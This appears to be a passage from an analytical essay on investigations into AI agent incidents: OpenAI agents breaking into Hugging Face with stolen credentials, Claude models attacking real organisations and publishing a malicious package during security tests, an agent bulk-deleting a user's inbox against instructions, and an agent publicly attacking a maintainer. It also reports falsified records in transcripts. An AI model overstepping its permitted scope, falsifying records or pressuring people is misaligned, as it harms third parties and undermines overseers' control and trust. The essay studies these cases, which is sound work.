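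Other agents refused some actions but not others. One realised that it could restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using, but held back because of the "huge ethical risks", in Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase of its reasoning. It kept using its stolen credentials. Another agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group for consent. A different agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email appears to be the one that had found the first way into Hugging Face.

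These agents gave weight to some harms. The same agent might seem scrupulous to someone who saw only the veto and indifferent to someone who saw only the break-in. Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

No agent tried to alert a person, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some of these reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others that they had nobody to tell. The agents had no obvious way to report the attack, but that is a weak excuse, because they did not look for a way and had spent days getting around much harder obstacles.

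For most of the agents that joined, the evidence supports direct intent to break into Hugging Face as a means of learning about the scorer. They knew this was out of scope and did it anyway. None of the labelled motives suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face, so any damage to the company is better described as a side effect. It is harder to say whether they foresaw that damage as virtually certain, because their reasoning dealt much more with permission than with consequences.

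### What the investigators couldn't establish

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and the company agreed to cover June 26 to July 13, which left out similar behaviour during training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They could not ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

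The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI analysts to do most of the reading. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and often accepted an agent's view of its own conduct uncritically, which may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. The researchers can't rule out that the analysts deliberately misled them. They also had no time to check the labels for the 100 agents carefully, so the split between 60% and 30% is a rough estimate. The conclusion that the scorer mattered more than the answers is better supported, because the agents had spent more than a day trying to fool the scorer before they turned to Hugging Face.

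At least 96 of the transcripts contained falsified records. An early search for deception missed them all, and the researchers found them only on their third visit. The ones they found were obvious tests and probably didn't distort the overall picture, but more skilful falsifications would have been harder to find.

The most serious gap is that they couldn't run the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. They could read its agents' stated reasons for attacking Hugging Face, but they couldn't change the situation and see what happened. A direct test would be to tell new copies of the model that the scorer doesn't read transcripts. If the copies then submitted their flags and ignored Hugging Face, this would confirm that the original agents had attacked it to get past the scorer. If the copies attacked it anyway, their peers or a general urge to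 explore would be a better explanation.

METR had proposed a more thorough kind of investigation. It wants AI companies to log every incident in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and examine the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder's summary, the main questions are what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. They could run the models, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They might also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

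The OpenAI inquiry provided the transcripts and interviews but did not cover the training data, so it could support conclusions about what the agents were trying to do, but not about how they acquired those aims. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Whether Claude took real targets for simulated ones

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a flag belonging to a fictional company. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

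Anthropic at first concluded that the models had mistaken real targets for parts of a simulation. It thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. In September, after more tests, Anthropic withdrew this assessment and said it should not have relied only on what the models had written to make such strong claims about what they believed.

In these cases, the warning was evidence that the systems were real. Like the text file on the hospital server, it contained facts but no stated conclusion, and the three models drew different conclusions.

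Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

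Anthropic sees this gap as a sign of biased reasoning. Part of it may be justified, though, because the separate copies were not given the rest of the transcript, including the assurance that there was no internet access. A model that relies on this assurance has reason to expect a very realistic simulation. Anthropic therefore also edited the transcripts and restarted the models from important points, which gives better evidence of what each model was responding to.

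| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Continued about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the site was on the public internet | Never published the package by its original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to do it |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a company several years old | Acted against it in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
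| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | Acted against it in about 23% of runs, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never acted against it |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | Backed off in 0% of runs, compared with 5.5% before |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Backed off in every run |

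Mythos 5 did take account of whether its target was real, because it did not publish the package when plainly told that the target was real. Weaker evidence did not have the same effect. Stronger signs of realism just before it committed to its plan made it acknowledge more often that the target might be real, in 88% of runs instead of about 11%, but it took the harmful route in about 45% of runs either way. If the model had made an honest mistake, it should have become more cautious as its doubts grew.

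It isn't clear that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's activations gave only weak signs of hidden doubt. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when it thought its answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise. These results are consistent with a model that avoided a conclusion that would have ended its task. Anthropic calls the model's conduct reckless, and the evidence falls short of oblique intent because Mythos 5 didn't treat harm to strangers as virtually certain.

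Some evidence also supports a more reactive explanation. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of runs. If the model had taken three more steps after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The reminder was still in its input, so the model's own recent activity seems to have outweighed it. The harness had also compacted the transcript twice. When questioned just before the second compaction, Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems, but just afterwards it did so about 40% of the time. In this case, compaction may have weakened the model's excuses rather than removed a warning.

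Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, one with nearly the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. When asked, it identified the company as real in 89% of answers. It also claimed to have permission in 75%, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise. Evidence that the company was real therefore added nothing to what it already believed, but it held back when it saw evidence that it lacked permission. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that it had none. It had misjudged the limits of its task and hardly ever questioned them, which suggests carelessness about permission rather than a wish to harm the company.

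The third model, an unreleased research model, recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models behave better. Anthropic later replayed the same moment many times, and the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. The original run was therefore poor evidence that the model had a stable concern for real companies.

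But this model doesn't seem to have been determined to attack anyone either. Its assigned target had shut down partway through the exercise, so it couldn't finish the task. When Anthropic added a way to end the task without penalty, the model gave up within four steps of discovering the shutdown in every run. In a fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A software fault prevented this, and the model tried seven more times. It also broke into other organisations' systems, which it took to be part of the exercise. Both models might have done no harm if they had been able to stop, so their persistence is weak evidence that they valued the flag above other people's property. Nobody has reported whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have ended their task if they could have done so without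 penalty.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the periods in question. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic came from a separate inquiry into the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### A challenge from a maintainer

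UK AISI reported another incident involving Mythos 5 in August 2026. During a security test, the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet and continued after a software project's maintainer challenged it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain this case.

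An objection from a person affected is usually a stronger warning than a technical clue, because it is harder to mistake for part of the environment. But Mythos 5 may not have believed that the maintainer was real. Anthropic built simulated exercises based partly on this incident, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In about a quarter of those harmful runs, it accepted that the computer systems were real but took the people it met for bots or actors. It was right about the people, because the exercises were simulated, but it may have reasoned the same way about the real maintainer.

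Before concluding that the model was indifferent to the maintainer's objection, an observer would therefore need evidence that the model thought a person had written it. The model's reply might provide some if it changed its story to win the maintainer over. That would show it had registered the objection, but people also try to persuade characters in a game, so it might not have thought the maintainer was real.

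An OpenAI agent similarly questioned whether to spend test currency that belonged to someone else, then justified spending it. Its doubt suggests that it noticed the problem without any outside warning. The justification could have been a sincere mistake about who was allowed to use the currency, or an excuse for a decision it had already made. To help distinguish these, researchers could restart the agent from just after it expressed doubt and correct the fact its justification relied on. The agent should then stop if it had been mistaken, but would probably find another excuse if it had been making one.

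### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete or archive. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model carry out tasks on a user's computer. She had told it to wait for her approval, but it began deleting emails in bulk. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer and stopped it there.

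Yue thought her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that compaction had removed her original instruction. The same workflow had worked on a smaller test inbox, which supports this explanation. If she was right, the agent no longer had the prohibition when it started deleting, so we can't tell from its first deletions whether it gave her wishes any weight.

Compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting after her later messages, because she sent them once the deletions had begun. They may have reached the model too late, since a harness can hold a user's messages until the current round of tool calls ends. Or the model may have read them and continued. Logs of when each order entered the model's input could settle this. Without them, the evidence supports a lost instruction as the reason the deletions started but doesn't establish why they continued.

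The agent later told Yue that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. But she had just restated the instruction in her question, so the agent's answer is weak evidence that it knew it was defying her at the time.

### The case of MJ Rathbun

In the same month, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted people to do that kind of task. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI.

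Shambaugh refused the agent's contribution to the project, but he did not warn the agent that a public attack would hurt anyone. After people objected to its post, the agent published an apology, so it seems to have taken their objections into account. This case is therefore weaker evidence of an agent continuing after a warning than the case of the deleted inbox.

The post about Shambaugh is better evidence of an intention to pressure someone. It was about his character and motives, so the damage to his reputation is hard to describe as a side effect of defending the code. The agent probably meant the criticism either to get its change accepted or to respond to what it saw as an insult.

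The source of that aim is less certain. The agent's anonymous operator later published the file that described its personality, which told the agent to have strong opinions, to stand its ground when it was right and not to let people intimidate it. The operator denied telling it to write the post. If that is true, the agent chose the target and the method itself, but it may have taken its combative attitude from the file. The aim could still count as the agent's objective even if the file influenced it.

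Someone with access to the same model could test the file's influence by giving the same refusal to new copies of the agent, some with the lines about standing its ground and some without. If only the copies with those lines attacked the maintainer, the operator could prevent the next attack by rewriting the file. If both groups attacked, the tendency would more likely come from the model or the rest of the agent's setup, and other operators' agents might share it. The test couldn't show whether the operator was telling the truth about the original post.
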